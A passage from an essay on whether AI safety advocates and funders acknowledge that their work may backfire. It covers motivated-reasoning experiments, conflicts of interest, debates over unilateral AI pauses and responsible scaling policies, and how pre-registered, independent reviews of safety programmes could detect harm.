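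Ditto and colleagues concede that such explanations are very hard to rule out. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), a reply to critics, they defend their choice of studies by saying they included only those that allowed the strongest conclusions about bias. But in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard designs often can't establish the cause.

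Newer experiments better separate the influence of wishes from that of prior beliefs. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies, with 4,010 participants, in which some people judged a study's quality before learning its results. People who knew the results judged quality differently from this group, depending on both what they already believed and what they wanted to be true.

Tyler Hubeny and colleagues removed differences in prior knowledge by giving people made-up loyalties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. People were more willing to accept statements that flattered their team, such as that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

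Real party loyalties had no such effect in an experiment by Little and Nunnari (2025), *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. The order in which people receive information shouldn't affect a rational person's final opinion, so the experiment varied that order. Participants read about proposals that American voters had decided in referendums, and learned which party's politicians supported each one either before or after the other information. The order made no difference.

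Little and Nunnari then told other participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposal. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

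That should worry safety advocates and their opponents equally, since both argue about AI professionally. But these experiments tested ordinary Americans on political questions, and they can't show that any particular rebuttal is motivated. In a later review, Celniker and colleagues (2024) conclude that people clearly favour their own side, but that researchers still disagree about why they do and whether it is irrational.

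### Pressure and candour

People who work on AI safety have several reasons to reject evidence that their work backfired. Someone who has spent ten years on a line of research would have to accept that it did harm. A charity that reports causing harm may lose its donors, and a donor who admits to a harmful grant may look careless. Employees of AI companies also often own shares in them. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, and his interviewer, Wiblin, put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't simply trust him.

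Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that almost anything people do about AI could have harmful side effects, and that he has to live with the possibility that his overall impact will be negative. He thought the odds of doing good were closer to 50–50 than to 51–49, but that estimate concerned effects over billions of years. Wiblin thought 60–40 was reasonable for some technical work if they judged the results in a few decades, and Karnofsky mostly agreed.

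This suggests that safety advocates do sometimes consider backfire. But a general admission that safety work might do harm is easy to make, because it doesn't identify a mistake or commit anyone to stopping anything. Advocates can even use it to dismiss criticism. If every project might do harm, a critic with evidence against one project seems to be saying nothing new. The compiler of *Quotes* doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of AI safety work without making an arbitrary judgement. If that is right, it undermines confident claims of benefit as much as confident claims of backfire.

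Specific admissions are more useful. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had badly misjudged how large models would need to be for some of his follow-up research to work. He also thought his critics, who were objecting to RLHF, had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

Advocates also accuse one another of doing harm. In autumn 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which safety-minded companies stop building advanced AI and their employees quit, whatever competitors do. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants safety-minded companies to be in the lead, and SURA would have removed them. He also thinks SURA makes a pause less likely, which is a backfire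 claim in the strict sense.

Mowshowitz replied that extreme versions might do harm but that he expects reasonable ones to help, even without a global pause. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea, and proposed that a company could pause and then resume training if nobody followed. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Alexander's alternative amounts to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". In December, Ben Pace (2026) also criticised Alexander's position in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, but said he didn't want to win by the sheer number of replies.

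These writers are probably not protecting the movement's reputation, since they are having this argument in public. However, they are mostly debating mechanisms that have been argued for rather than tested. They could test part of the dispute by checking whether companies became more careless after losing safety-minded staff, and whether prominent resignations changed what lawmakers did.

### Reviews that could find harm

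In his interview, Karnofsky informally reviewed his 2023 work with Christiano and the evaluation group METR on responsible scaling policies. In these policies, an AI company says what protections it will adopt once its models reach certain abilities. He reported that lawmakers had borrowed heavily from them. But some companies had made promises he thought they wouldn't keep, and had found it painful to revise them because outsiders saw any change as a betrayal.

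Many people believed the policies committed each company to stop if it couldn't meet its own standards, even if its rivals carried on. Karnofsky said this was never the intention. Readers can check this claim, which matters because people often redefine a project's aim after it disappoints. He says METR's original documents included an exception for cases where rivals carried on. He didn't estimate what the companies would have done without the policies, and readers can't check that. He was also reviewing an idea he had helped to create.

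A formal review would address these weaknesses, and most of the work has to happen before the project starts. Suppose a funder plans to pay for 100 people to train in AI safety, and worries that some will take jobs making AI more powerful. It could write down in advance that it will count how many do so within three years and compare them with applicants it narrowly rejected. If 40% of the trainees and 35% of the rejected applicants took such jobs, the training probably moved about five people into that work, not 40, though with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. The same comparison would show how many people the training moved into safety research, so the funder would have to use the same counterfactual for both the benefit and the harm.

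Choosing the measures early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The CARET team, for example, could stop its trial early because it was already counting lung cancers in both groups. Funders could also name a result that would make them end a programme. Fixed measures can still miss harm nobody thought of, so a reviewer should look for other effects and label them as unplanned findings.

Outside reviewers help only if they can report bad news without hurting their own prospects. A researcher who hopes for the funder's next grant isn't very independent, even if they work elsewhere. Funders could hire people who evaluate crime or health programmes and pay them the same whatever they find. They could also ask a critic to agree on the measures beforehand, so that neither side can reject the test once it knows the result. Reviewers could judge the quality of the evidence before seeing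 which side it favours, as some participants did in *Of preferences and priors*.

Finally, before funders know the results of the review, they should promise to publish it. If a funder reviews ten programmes, finds that three did harm and publishes only the results for the other seven, readers will conclude that its programmes never backfire. Publishing all ten would give opponents of AI safety three examples to quote, and some would leave out the other seven. But it would make the seven good results much easier to believe, and other funders could avoid repeating the three mistakes.
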